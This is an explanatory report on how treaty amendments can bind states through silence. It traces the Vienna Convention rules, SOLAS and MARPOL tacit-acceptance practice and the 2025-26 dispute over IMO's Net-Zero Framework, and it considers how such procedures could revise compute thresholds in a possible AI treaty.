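# Tacit acceptance and opt-out amendment of multilateral treaties, and its use for AI thresholds

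## How silence can bind a state to a treaty amendment

A multilateral treaty is a written agreement among three or more states, and most modern ones contain a procedure for changing their text. Under the older procedure, explicit acceptance, an amendment takes effect only after a set number of parties have formally accepted it. Under tacit acceptance, an adopted amendment counts as accepted on a set date unless enough parties object before then. States use tacit acceptance mostly for annexes, the parts of a treaty that hold technical rules, lists or numbers (some treaties call them schedules or appendices). Treaties on ship safety, civil aviation, chemical weapons and the ozone layer all have procedures that can bind a state that stays silent. A treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) with numerical limits would probably need one too, because the numbers would go out of date long before governments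 were ready to negotiate a new treaty.

### The ordinary rule

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 sets out the general law on how states make, change and leave treaties. Under Article 39, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement. Article 40 adds a procedure for multilateral treaties. Every contracting state must be notified of a proposed amendment and has the right to take part in deciding what to do about it and in negotiating any resulting agreement. Under Article 40(4), that agreement does not bind a party that does not join it, so a majority cannot impose an amendment on the rest. Article 41 also lets a smaller group of parties change the treaty among themselves if the treaty provides for it, or if the treaty does not prohibit it and the change neither affects the other parties' rights and duties nor undermines the purpose of the treaty as a whole.

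The drawback of this rule is that two versions of a treaty can be in force at once. Suppose states A and B accept an amendment and state C does not. The new text then applies between A and B, but the old text still applies between A and C, because Article 30(4)(b) provides that the treaty both states have joined governs their relations. Unless it declares otherwise, a state D that joins later is a party to the amended treaty in its dealings with A and B and to the unamended treaty in its dealings with C.

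An amendment that binds only the states that accept it is untidy but workable for duties between pairs of states, such as extradition, but it works badly where the rule has to be the same for everyone. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, describes a 1995 amendment to the Convention on the Rights of the Child that raised the size of the convention's expert committee from ten members to eighteen. The amendment came into force on 18 November 2002, when two-thirds of the parties had accepted it, but under the convention it bound only the parties that had accepted it. Read literally, this meant the committee had eighteen members for some states and ten for others. The parties sensibly treated the amendment as binding on all of them, although that was not what the treaty provided.

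All of Article 40 is a default, however, which applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides". Article 11 also allows a state to consent to a treaty by signature, ratification and the other usual acts "or by any other means if so agreed". States can therefore agree, when they join a treaty, that their later silence will count as acceptance of certain changes. The Vienna Convention itself treats silence this way for reservations, the statements by which a joining state excludes or alters a provision for itself. Under Article 20(5), unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state counts as having accepted another's reservation if it raises no objection within twelve months of being notified of it, or by the date on which it joins the treaty, if that is later.

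### Seven sets of amendments, none in force

States' best-documented practical reason for wanting such a rule comes from shipping. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) contains safety rules for merchant ships. Governments concluded a new version in London on 17 June 1960, and it came into force on 26 May 1965. Its depositary was the United Nations' shipping agency, now the International Maritime Organization (IMO). A depositary is the government or organisation that keeps a treaty's official record and circulates amendments and objections.

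The *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1960*, reproduced in the maritime law database i-law, could enter into force twelve months after fifteen countries had accepted it, including seven with at least a million gross tons of shipping each. An amendment needed a two-thirds vote to be adopted, then formal acceptance by two-thirds of all the parties, including two-thirds of the governments on the Maritime Safety Committee, the agency's technical body. It could take effect twelve months after those acceptances.

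Governments adopted seven sets of amendments under these rules, one each in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969 and 1971, and two in 1973, one of which dealt with grain. *Conventions*, IMO's own explanation of how its treaties work, lists six, apparently because it counts by year. It also reports that none of the amendments received enough acceptances to come into force.

Amendments were delayed partly because the treaty needed a fixed fifteen acceptances to enter into force, while an amendment needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, a number that grows with the membership. Two-thirds comes to fifteen acceptances with 22 parties, sixteen with 23, and sixty with 90. According to IMO, amendments to its early conventions normally needed more acceptances than the conventions themselves had needed to enter into force, and the percentage requirement caused the long delays.

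The number of acceptances needed can also rise while governments are still working towards it. Many treaties, including the 1960 convention in its Article IX, do not specify whether two-thirds refers to the parties at the time of adoption or the parties now. Where a treaty deposited with the UN Secretary-General is silent on the point, the United Nations counts the parties at the time of acceptance, a practice it calls the "moving target" approach. So an amendment adopted when a treaty has 60 parties needs 40 acceptances, but if 30 more states join in the meantime it needs 60. Drafters can solve this problem without treating silence as acceptance. A 1999 amendment to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed a flat twenty acceptances, and a 2002 agreement on the privileges of the International Criminal Court counts two-thirds of the states that were parties when the amendment was adopted.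 Such rules lower the number needed or at least keep it from rising. But each government counted must still act to accept the amendment, which was the other part of the problem with SOLAS.

The amendments probably failed because governments were slow to accept them rather than opposed to them. Every set had won its two-thirds vote before it went out for acceptance, and in 1974 governments wrote all of them into a new convention. Formal acceptance requires a decision by ministries and sometimes a parliament, and under the 1960 rules a government that had not yet decided held up an amendment as much as one that opposed it. The 1973 sets are weaker evidence of slowness, since the new convention soon made it pointless to accept them, but governments had about eight years to deal with the 1966 set. The 1966 changes became binding treaty law only when the 1974 convention replaced the old one between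 its own parties on 25 May 1980, more than thirteen years later.

The 1960 convention already allowed silence to bind a state to an amendment. Once two-thirds of the parties had accepted an amendment, it would have bound all the others except those that had declared beforehand that they did not accept it. By a special majority, the parties could also designate an amendment as so important that any government that declared against it, and had not accepted it within a year of its entry into force, would cease to be a party to the treaty. These provisions were never used against any state, because silence counted as acceptance only after two-thirds of the parties had expressly accepted the amendment.

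The Load Lines Convention of 1966, which limits how heavily operators may load a ship, had a similar problem to SOLAS. The agency's Assembly adopted amendments to it on 12 October 1971. The agency's Secretary-General sent them out the following June, with a note drawing particular attention to the Assembly's wish for acceptance at the earliest possible date. i-law's *1971 Amendments to the International Convention on Load Lines, 1966* still lists them as not in force.

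Three days after that vote, at the same session, IMCO (1971), as IMO was then called, passed a resolution for "a thorough study" of its amendment procedures, which it said needed to be more in keeping with technological advances and social needs. Governments addressed this by building tacit acceptance into the collision regulations of 1972, the pollution convention of 1973 and the new SOLAS of 1974. IMO now says an amendment usually takes 18 to 24 months to come into force.

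### The steps, and what an objection does

Tacit procedures differ a good deal in their numbers and much less in their order of events. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, is a convenient example because Article 21, on its annexes, is written out in full:

1. A party proposes a change, and the secretariat sends the text to all parties, under Kyoto at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
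2. A body of the treaty adopts the change. The Kyoto parties must try for consensus and may, as a last resort, adopt by three-fourths of those present and voting.
3. The depositary circulates the adopted text. Under Kyoto the clock starts with this notice and not with the vote.
4. An objection period runs, in which parties may object. Kyoto gives them six months; the Rotterdam Convention, on trade in hazardous chemicals, gives them a year for most of its annexes.
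5. When the period ends, the silent parties count as having accepted.
6. The amendment enters into force. Under Kyoto this happens on the day the objection period ends, while other treaties add an interval in which governments can change their own law.

Tacit acceptance speeds up only the steps after the second. Parties must still agree on the change, and if they cannot, there is no amendment for states to accept by staying silent.

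The effect of silence also depends on the step at which it counts. Under the 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism, a proposal to add a treaty to the annex counts as adopted unless a third of the parties object within 180 days. This is weaker than tacit acceptance, because the adopted change then needs 22 formal ratifications and binds only the states that have ratified it.

The main difference between treaties lies in what happens when a state does object. There are five forms:

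- A blocking minority, meaning a set number or weight of objecting parties, stops the change for everyone, as under SOLAS 1974.
- A state notifies the others that its national practice will differ from the new standard, as under the Chicago Convention on civil aviation.
- One objection takes the change out of the silent procedure and sends it to a vote, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.
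- Each state may opt out alone, by a notice that keeps the amendment from binding it while the others go ahead, as with most annexes to the Rotterdam Convention.
- Nobody may opt out, and a change adopted by the proper body binds every party, as with adjustments to the limits on substances already controlled under the Montreal Protocol.

Individual opt-outs, like Article 40, can leave different parties under different rules, but a state has to act to stay outside the amendment. A blocking-minority rule avoids this split because the amendment binds either all parties or none. The United Nations handbook recommends that amendments enter into force for all parties at once, either after a specific number have consented or when none has objected within a set period. It also concedes that states are generally reluctant to be bound by what they have not accepted, and that most treaties therefore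 bind only the parties that accept an amendment. The no-objection version has a further drawback that the recommendation does not address, which is that it gives every party a veto, even in a treaty with many parties. In the handbook's own example, a 1958 agreement on motor vehicle parts, an amendment was rejected if any party applying the regulation in question objected within three months.

### Why an AI treaty would have numbers to revise

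The number most likely to need such a procedure in an AI treaty is a compute threshold, the amount of computation used to train an AI model above which legal duties or prohibitions apply. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetical steps such as multiplications. The European Union's AI Act has such a threshold in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model's provider then has extra duties to assess and reduce risk.

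A common rule of thumb is that training computation equals six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the European threshold.

Legislators use training computation as a stand-in for what a model can do, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. It becomes a less reliable measure over time. Better training methods and better data let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so models of the kind the drafters worried about begin to fall below the threshold, and the parties would want to lower it. Cheaper hardware also lets more developers exceed the threshold with models that are no longer close to the most capable, and there will be calls to raise it. The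 parties may also have to revisit what counts toward the total, for instance whether to include computation used for further training after the main run.

Delay can leave an AI compute threshold far too high. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given capability halves every year. A threshold left unchanged for the thirteen years that the 1966 shipping amendments took would end up roughly 8,000 times too high. After two years, the upper end of what IMO now reports, it would be four times too high. That is still a poor fit, but a cautious initial threshold could allow for it.

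The need to update a compute threshold by tacit acceptance is clearer than states' willingness to allow it. The Kyoto Protocol's tacit acceptance procedure excludes Annex A, which lists the gases and sectors covered, and Annex B, which lists each country's emission limit. Changes to either annex must go through the protocol's ordinary amendment procedure, and a change to Annex B also needs the written consent of the country concerned. Annexes added later may contain only lists, forms and other descriptive material. A compute threshold is expressed in a technical unit, but it determines which companies have legal duties and in which countries. A government with large AI developers could reasonably argue that the threshold should be treated like the emission limits and excluded from tacit acceptance.

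## A blocking minority and a fixed date: the shipping conventions

SOLAS 1974 replaced an earlier convention whose amendments had never come into force. The tacit acceptance procedure in its Article VIII became the usual model for shipping treaties. Under the text reproduced in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, governments know from the day of the vote when an amendment to most of the technical rules will take effect, unless objectors block it.

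### From proposal to entry into force

A contracting government, the convention's term for a party, sends its proposal to IMO's Secretary-General, who must circulate it at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it. Every IMO member can sit on that committee. Article VIII also lets parties to SOLAS that do not belong to IMO take part when the committee deals with amendments. The convention's name for this enlarged meeting is the expanded Maritime Safety Committee.

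Only contracting governments count in the vote. Two-thirds of those present and voting must support the amendment, and at least one-third of all contracting governments must be present. An absent government therefore does not affect the majority, although its absence could in principle leave the meeting without a quorum.

The Secretary-General then sends the adopted text to all the contracting governments, which have two years to object unless the committee, again by a two-thirds vote, sets a different period of at least one year. The amendment fails for everyone if more than one-third of the contracting governments object in that time, or if the objectors' merchant fleets add up to at least half of the world's gross tonnage, a measure of ships' internal volume. Otherwise, it counts as accepted when the period ends and enters into force six months later.

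An amendment therefore takes at least 24 months from circulation to entry into force: six before the committee considers it, twelve for objections and six more before it takes effect. With the default objection period, the minimum is 36 months. Neither figure includes drafting, which often takes IMO's sub-committees several years.

Governments can also amend SOLAS at a special conference, which IMO must call if one contracting government requests it and at least a third of them agree. The conference adopts amendments by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, and the same rules on silence and objection then apply "unless the Conference decides otherwise". That exception allows a faster process, and in May 1994 a conference resolved that, in exceptional circumstances, a future conference could cut the objection period to six months, which would bring an amendment into force a year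 after adoption.

Unless an amendment provides otherwise, a change to the structure of ships applies only to ships whose keels are laid, or which reach a similar stage of construction, on or after the date the amendment enters into force. Ships commonly stay in service for 25 years or more, so a structural rule may be in force for decades before it covers the whole fleet. Negotiators of an AI treaty would similarly have to decide whether a new threshold applies to models already trained.

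### What silence cannot change

Amendments to the articles of SOLAS and to Chapter I of its annex still need explicit acceptance. Chapter I contains the general provisions, including which ships the rules cover, how governments survey and certify them, and what inspectors may do in foreign ports. An amendment to these parts takes effect six months after two-thirds of the contracting governments have accepted it, and only for the governments that have done so. Each government that accepts later is bound six months after its own acceptance. The same rule applies to Article VIII, which sets out the tacit acceptance procedure, so governments cannot use that procedure to make tacit acceptance easier.

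Tacit acceptance can be much faster than explicit acceptance. In November 1988 governments adopted a protocol to SOLAS that aligned the timing of different ship surveys, which meant changing Chapter I. It needed formal acceptances and came into force in February 2000, more than eleven years later. The same governments had adopted rules for roll-on/roll-off ferries in October 1988, subject to tacit acceptance, and according to i-law these were in force by 29 April 1990, eighteen months later. The comparison is a little unfair to explicit acceptance, because the protocol was a separate treaty with its own conditions for entry into force.

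Tacit acceptance has bound governments to new kinds of duty as well as to revised numbers. Governments can use it to amend everything in the SOLAS annex outside Chapter I, and to add whole new chapters. They adopted six between 1994 and 2014, and a seventh, on ships carrying industrial personnel, in 2022. Chapter IX requires shipping companies to run a safety management system, and Chapter XIV covers ships in polar waters. In December 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a conference adopted rules on the security of ships and ports, a subject that SOLAS had hardly touched before. The rules took effect on 1 July 2004.

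### What happens to a state that objects

If too few states object to block the amendment, it enters into force for every party except the objectors. SOLAS therefore combines a blocking minority with individual opt-outs. An objecting state can later withdraw its objection and be bound by the new rule.

However, an objection that fails to block an amendment can put the objecting state's ships at a disadvantage. A ship carries certificates from the state whose flag it flies, and inspectors in other countries normally accept these as proof that it meets the required standard. Under Article VIII(d)(i), a government that has accepted an amendment no longer has to honour an objecting state's certificates on the matters the amendment covers. If the amendment deals with lifeboats, for example, that government's port inspectors can check the lifeboats themselves and hold the ship to the new rule,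 but the objecting state's certificates remain good for fire safety and radio equipment.

When France approved the convention, it entered a reservation that it would not recognise any use of this provision against its own ships, because the provision was "contrary to international law". France gave no further argument in the declaration, but one is easy to supply. Under the ordinary law of treaties, a state that does not join an amendment keeps its rights under the old text, and Article VIII(d)(i) takes some of those rights away. The obvious reply is that every party agreed to this arrangement when it joined SOLAS. That reply is good in law, but anyone who makes it must accept that an objection under SOLAS is less than a full opt-out.

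A government that only needs more time can give notice, instead of objecting, that it will not apply the amendment for up to a year after it enters into force. The committee can allow a longer delay by a two-thirds vote, but only when it adopts the amendment. Other governments must continue to honour the certificates of a state that has given such a notice. The government can give notice at any time before the amendment enters into force, even after the objection period has ended. With the shortest objection period, it has twelve months to object and another six to give notice of a delay.

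States that join SOLAS later join it as amended, with neither choice for amendments already accepted. A party that dislikes how the rules are changing can withdraw, but only after the convention has been in force for it for five years, and withdrawal normally takes effect a year after notice.

These terms make it risky to be one of only a few objectors. If a block succeeds, there is no amendment and no one is penalized. If it fails, the objectors' ships face closer inspection until their governments give way. A government that doubts whether others will join it therefore has good reason to stay silent or take the year's delay. The pressure works because merchant ships need foreign ports. A company that trains AI models at home would not face the same pressure unless the other parties controlled something it wanted, such as access to their markets or chips.

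### MARPOL's shorter clock

The International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL), which IMO also administers, has a similar procedure in Article 16. Its technical rules are in six annexes, each covering one kind of pollution, such as oil, sewage or exhaust gases. Proposals again circulate for six months. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting in IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee can then adopt an amendment, and Article 16 sets no quorum.

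The two treaties differ most in their objection periods. Under *article 16 amendments*, the committee must set a period of at least ten months each time it adopts an amendment. The amendment enters into force six months after acceptance, so it can take effect sixteen months after adoption, two months sooner than under SOLAS.

The committee used that minimum in October 2016, when it adopted rules requiring ships to record and report their fuel consumption. IMO's published resolution set 1 September 2017 as the date of acceptance and 1 March 2018 as the date of entry into force. Shipowners could therefore read both dates in the resolution itself, and only a blocking minority of states could prevent the rules from taking effect on schedule.

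MARPOL's parties have more ways to avoid being bound by silence. When the committee adopts an amendment to an annex, it can decide to require explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, together holding at least half the world's tonnage. This option later mattered in the dispute over the Net-Zero Framework, a plan to price ships' carbon emissions. Any party can also notify IMO, before an annex amendment enters into force, that it will not be bound without its express approval. This is easier than objecting because the government does not have to oppose the amendment, or even to have decided whether it does.

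Adding a new annex to MARPOL also requires the procedure for amending its articles. Governments could add a chapter on polar shipping to SOLAS by tacit acceptance, but MARPOL's Annex VI, on air pollution, needed a separate protocol. Governments adopted that protocol in 1997, and it came into force in 2005. After that, they could amend the annex tacitly, as they did with the fuel rules. MARPOL therefore comes closer than SOLAS to the principle that a state must agree expressly to a new subject but may be bound by silence to changes within it.

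### Counting to a block among 108 parties

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each convention has 108 parties, about the number bound by MARPOL's Annex VI in 2025.

| | SOLAS | MARPOL |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to adopt, if all 108 vote | 72 | 72 |
| Objecting states needed to block | 37 | 36 |
| Share of world gross tonnage needed to block | 50% | 50% |
| Shortest objection period | 12 months | 10 months |
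| Shortest time from adoption to entry into force | 18 months | 16 months |

The one-state difference in the second row comes from the wording. A third of 108 is exactly 36, so it takes 37 states to object under SOLAS, which requires "more than one-third", and 36 under MARPOL, which requires "not less than one-third".

That small difference can decide the outcome. Suppose all 108 parties vote and the result is 72 to 36, which is enough to adopt the amendment under either treaty. If the 36 that voted against it then object, they are one short of blocking it under SOLAS but have just enough to block it under MARPOL, although no party has changed sides. Whenever the number of parties is divisible by three, the losing side can block an amendment in this way under MARPOL if it passed by a bare two-thirds majority. Drafters who want the vote to be final should require objections from "more than"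 one third of the parties.

Full attendance is unusual, and the objection period matters more as a check when fewer governments attend. SOLAS requires only 36 of the 108 parties to be present. If exactly 36 attended and all voted, 24 governments, less than a quarter of the parties, could adopt an amendment. The other 84 would still receive the text, and any 37 parties could block it by objecting.

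The tonnage test requires far fewer states. Shipowners tend to register their ships where it suits them commercially, so a few countries have built very large registries. In rounded figures for the mid-2020s, Liberia has about 17 per cent of the world's gross tonnage, Panama about 15 and the Marshall Islands about 12. Their combined 44 per cent is not enough, but adding Singapore (about 6) and Malta (about 5) brings the total to 55 per cent. These five governments can block an amendment even if the other 103 all want it, whereas blocking it by number of states would take 37.

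IMO describes this test in terms of governments "owning" half of the world's merchant tonnage, which is misleading. The treaty refers to states' merchant fleets, which in practice means the ships on their registers. Greek, Japanese and Chinese companies own many of the ships registered in Liberia and the Marshall Islands, whose governments own hardly any. Counting tonnage sensibly gives weight to the states that would have to certify most ships under a new rule, but it gives none to the countries where the owners or the coastal populations at risk live. A state's tonnage can also change quickly, because an owner can move a ship to another flag without selling it.

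Tonnage does not count when governments vote to adopt an amendment. A large majority of states with small fleets can outvote the states with the largest registries in the committee, but those states can then block the amendment during the objection period. The drafters may have intended this as a safeguard against rules made mostly by governments with few ships. SOLAS itself similarly needed 25 states with at least half the world's tonnage to enter into force. A rule that counted shares of computing power instead of tonnage would give the few countries where most large AI models are trained the same kind of protection and the same power to block changes.

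The tonnage test is harder for objectors to meet when a treaty has patchy membership, because the threshold is half of the world's fleet, including ships whose flag states have not joined. If the parties together had only 80 per cent of world tonnage, objectors would need 50 of those 80 points, or 62.5 per cent of the parties' own fleet. If the parties had less than half the world's tonnage, they could not block an amendment on this ground at all.

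### The record since 1981

i-law's list of amendments to SOLAS 1974 has 58 entries, adopted between 1981 and 2018, and gives a date of entry into force for every one of them. A few entries split one resolution between two dates, so the number of separate decisions is slightly smaller. Even so, the contrast with the 1960 convention is plain.

The list records only three national exceptions. The United Kingdom sent an objection, dated 7 December 1993, to April 1992 amendments on the construction of ships. Those amendments entered into force on 1 October 1994, so under the six-month rule they must have counted as accepted around 1 April, and the British objection came in time. The amendments did not bind the United Kingdom but took effect for the other parties. A set of December 1992 amendments took effect for Egypt in October 1995, a year later than for the other parties. Panama, then the world's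 largest ship registry, was exempt for a year from a 1994 regulation on the private organisations to which flag states delegate their surveys. Both delays were the longest that the one-year notice allows.

The list is a guide to the current text and was not compiled to record every objection, so three exceptions in 58 entries is probably an undercount. It also cannot prove that no amendment ever failed, because a blocked amendment would not have become part of the text. But there is no known case of objectors blocking an amendment to SOLAS or MARPOL. For a change to the appendix of MARPOL's annex on garbage, the University of Oregon's *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V* states that IMO received no notification of a block before the deadline of 1 February 2005. The change took effect that August.

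This record is evidence that the procedure works, but weaker evidence that governments welcomed every amendment. A silent government may support a rule, be indifferent to it, or have missed the deadline. The committee vote also removes most of the proposals that might have been blocked. With full attendance, the 37 states that could block a SOLAS amendment could already have defeated it in committee, and IMO's committees usually try for consensus anyway. The objection period matters mainly when many states miss the vote, when governments change their minds, or when the big registries are outvoted. None of these situations seems to have led to a block in over forty years.

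The list also allows a rough check of IMO's statement that amendments generally take 18 to 24 months to come into force. Of the 58 entries, 36 give the month of adoption. Of these, 22 came into force 18 to 24 months after adoption, and the other 14 took 25 to 50 months. Since none took less than 18 months, the 1994 resolution on faster action in exceptional circumstances has apparently not led to a quicker amendment in any of these cases, including the security rules of 2002, which took 19 months.

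The two fastest entries, from April and October 1988, concern roll-on/roll-off ferries. A year before the first of them, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Each set of rules was in force after eighteen months, the shortest time that Article VIII ordinarily allows. The slowest entries, amendments of May 1994 and May 1998, took fifty months because governments chose a late date when they adopted the rules, not because they were waiting for one another's signatures. Governments can also give different parts of one package different dates, as they did with a resolution of 2006 whose three annexes took effect in July 2008, January 2009 and July 2010.

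### Why IMO slowed down

By the 2010s the complaint about SOLAS was that it changed too often. In i-law's list, amendments came into force every year from 2006 to 2017, often on two separate dates. Each set could require new national legislation, instructions to surveyors, equipment and crew training. Frequent changes also caused problems for shipyards, since a ship takes years to design and build and the rules could change between contract and delivery. Tacit acceptance had removed the government delays that, under explicit acceptance, gave the industry long, unplanned periods of stability.

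The Maritime Safety Committee responded in 2014 with guidance that put SOLAS amendments on a four-year cycle. They would normally come into force on 1 January 2016, then on 1 January 2020, 2024 and every four years after that. For an amendment to come into force on one of these dates, the committee has to adopt it by 1 July two calendar years earlier (1 July 2018 for the 2020 date, for example), which leaves the eighteen months that Article VIII requires. The guidance covers SOLAS and the codes that SOLAS makes mandatory, but not MARPOL.

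Governments seem to have tried the same thing earlier. Many of the older amendments took effect in July of 1998, 2002, 2006 or 2010, four years apart. But governments let many others take effect in between, so the spacing did little to reduce the number of changes.

The newer cycle has had more effect. Governments adopted four sets of amendments between May 2016 and May 2018, and all four took effect on 1 January 2020, after waits of 44, 38, 31 and 20 months. No SOLAS amendment in the list came into force in 2018 or 2019. But the cycle is only the committee's policy, and it allows exceptions. The polar rules, adopted in November 2014, took effect in January 2017. Rules on ships' lifting appliances, adopted in June 2023, took effect in January 2026, halfway between two regular dates.

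The delay that a cycle adds would matter if the procedure were used for AI. An amendment adopted just before the July deadline takes effect after eighteen months, but one adopted just after it takes effect after five and a half years. If adoptions were spread evenly, the average wait would be three and a half years. Suppose again that the computation needed for a given AI capability halves every year. A compute threshold that was right at adoption would be about 11 times too high after the average wait and about 45 times too high after the longest.

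The case for a slow cycle is weaker for a compute threshold than for ship standards. A developer can compare its planned training computation with a new number without rebuilding anything, although it may have to run extra tests or apply for a licence if it is over the limit. But developers plan large training runs and buy chips well in advance, so they could fairly ask for some notice. That might justify a few months between acceptance and entry into force, as in the shipping treaties, but hardly four years between revisions.

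## Which changes may be made by silence: the dispute over shipping's carbon rules

For decades governments have used tacit acceptance to change the shipping conventions' rules on ships, equipment and fuel. In 2025 some of them tried to use it for a charge on greenhouse gas emissions. Their proposal, the Net-Zero Framework, is a draft amendment to MARPOL's Annex VI, which covers air pollution. Its main parts are a fuel standard and a charge on ships that fail to meet it. The standard would limit the greenhouse gases emitted for each unit of energy a ship uses, counting emissions from producing the fuel as well as from burning it. Each year would have two limits, one stricter than the other, and both would tighten between 2028 and 2035. A ship that exceeded either limit would have to buy "remedial units", at a price that depended on which limit it exceeded. The money would go into an international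 fund to reward ships that use very clean fuels and to help developing countries cut emissions from shipping.

### Two postponements

IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee normally approves a draft amendment for circulation, then votes on adoption at a later session. Green Award's *MEPC 83* (2025) calls the April 2025 vote to approve the framework unusual, because the committee seldom votes formally. The vote was 63 to 16 in favour, with 24 abstentions. The United States did not attend.

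The committee met again from 14 to 17 October 2025 for an extraordinary session to adopt the amendment by tacit acceptance. There, some governments proposed explicit acceptance instead, which MARPOL also allows. According to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) by BIMCO, an international association of shipowners, many states supported this proposal, while others insisted on the usual procedure. The French ship-inspection company Bureau Veritas writes in *Marine environment protection committee* that the question "crystallised the divide" among delegates.

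A drafting group prepared a text containing both options, according to the *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) by LISCR, which runs Liberia's ship registry. The full committee never reviewed that text or voted on which procedure to use. A vote was near when Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year, and the motion passed 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions.

The positions had changed little by the following spring. According to The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026), the United States asked IMO in March 2026 to stop considering the framework altogether. Nearly 100 delegations spoke about it at the committee's regular session in April and May. Lloyd's Register (2026), another ship-inspection company, concluded that no compromise was possible at that stage. The committee set up a working group, which met in September and November. According to The Maritime Executive's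 *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026), observers of the September meeting thought at least two-thirds of states supported a central system for pricing emissions and collecting the money. But the November meeting ended without an agreed text.

IMO had reserved 4 December 2026 for resuming the extraordinary session. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that the committee used the day to extend its regular session instead, which ruled out a vote on adoption. The delegates finished with a three-page outline. IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, told them the outline "is not agreed text" (quoted in The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027*, 2026), but Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*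 (2026) says the closing plenary approved it. Both can be right if the committee approved the outline only as a basis for more talks.

The outline is weaker than the 2025 draft. It starts with one emissions limit, which would split into two at an unspecified date, and it would let companies invest in projects to decarbonise shipping instead of paying into the fund. The committee plans a one-day session on 8 April 2027 and a longer one from 11 to 14 October, after which the extraordinary session could resume.

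The amendment procedure causes some of the remaining delay. A substantially changed text must circulate again before adoption. Even with MARPOL's shortest periods, a text approved in April 2027 and adopted that October could not enter into force before February 2029. This fits the estimate in *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, that a carbon price cannot begin before 2029. If governments had adopted the 2025 draft on schedule, it could have entered into force about two years earlier.

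### What explicit acceptance would have changed

Under MARPOL, a third of the parties can block an amendment under tacit acceptance, and two-thirds must accept it under explicit acceptance. These thresholds would be almost equivalent if every party responded, so the main difference is the effect of a government doing nothing, which helps the amendment under tacit acceptance and hinders it under explicit acceptance.

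The 2025 votes show roughly how much this matters. Suppose again that Annex VI has 108 parties, that governments stick to the positions they took in each vote, and that every government that voted to adjourn opposes the framework. The table leaves out tonnage.

| | April 2025: 63 for, 16 against | October 2025: 49 for, 57 against |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption (two-thirds of those voting) | 80% in favour: adopted | 46% in favour: not adopted |
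| Tacit acceptance (36 objections block) | 16 objections: accepted | 57 objections: blocked |
| Explicit acceptance (72 acceptances needed) | 63 acceptances: not accepted | 49 acceptances: not accepted |

With the April votes, the outcome depends on the procedure. The framework passes easily if silence counts as acceptance, but otherwise it falls nine acceptances short, even if all 63 supporters complete their domestic formalities. With the October votes, it would have lost the vote on adoption and never reached either procedure, and it would have failed under both anyway.

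The October column probably overstates the opposition, since a government could have voted to adjourn because it wanted more time. Even so, if the same governments had abstained on adoption, supporters would have needed votes from 22 of the 57 governments that voted to adjourn to reach a two-thirds majority.

Explicit acceptance would also have upset the draft's timetable. The drafters had assumed tacit acceptance and set fixed dates, with the first year of monitoring ships' emissions to start on 1 January 2028. Under explicit acceptance, nobody could have known when the amendment would take effect, or whether it ever would. BIMCO thought it unclear what would happen to requirements whose start dates passed before the amendment took effect, and did not rule out that some would apply retroactively.

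The history of Annex VI suggests that this worry was realistic. A framework adopted in October 2025 would have taken effect in mid-2033 if it had moved at the pace of the 1997 protocol that created the annex. By then, five of the eight years for which it set limits would have passed. Drafters could have avoided retroactive duties by counting the years from entry into force instead of naming calendar years, but shipowners ordering ships and fuel suppliers planning plants would still not have known when the rules would start.

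Explicit acceptance would also have left out every party that had not yet accepted, including those that were merely slow. A charge that covered only some flags would have given shipowners a reason to register their ships under flags it did not cover.

### Whether silence can approve a charge

While the framework was being drafted, several governments argued that an economic measure went beyond the scope of MARPOL. The convention's annexes mostly regulate what ships may discharge, what fuel they may burn and what equipment they must carry. The framework would also have collected large sums from shipping companies and placed them in an international fund. A government could reasonably say that by joining MARPOL it had agreed to let technical rules change without its signature, but not to let a charge on its shipping companies be introduced the same way.

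This argument was stronger because the draft was unfinished. LISCR notes that governments had left it to later guidelines to settle how the fund's money would be spent and who would decide. Such guidelines do not go through MARPOL's amendment procedure. A government that stayed silent would therefore have accepted the charge before it knew who would control the money, and might have had no formal chance to object once it did know.

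Supporters of tacit acceptance could point to the convention's text, which makes that procedure the default for amending annexes and has no exception for economic measures. IMO's legal division had advised that governments could put the framework in MARPOL, subject to a decision by the parties. BIMCO adds that tacit acceptance has been the norm for amendments to MARPOL and SOLAS for fifty years. A government that opposed the charge would also not have had to accept it, since it could object or insist on its express approval.

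The supporters have the better case on the text alone. Their appeal to practice is weaker, because fifty years of amending technical rules by silence is little evidence that states meant to allow a charge. Even BIMCO, which wants governments to keep using tacit acceptance, describes the framework as unlike what MARPOL normally contains. The legal advice left the decision to the parties, who were divided.

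By November 2026 some delegations were arguing more broadly that mandatory contributions fall outside Annex VI altogether. If they are right, the explicit procedure proposed in October 2025 would not clearly solve the problem, because it is also a procedure for amending the annex. Governments might have to negotiate a new annex or a separate treaty instead. Explicit acceptance would suit a government that thinks a charge does belong in Annex VI but wants each country's parliament to approve it first.

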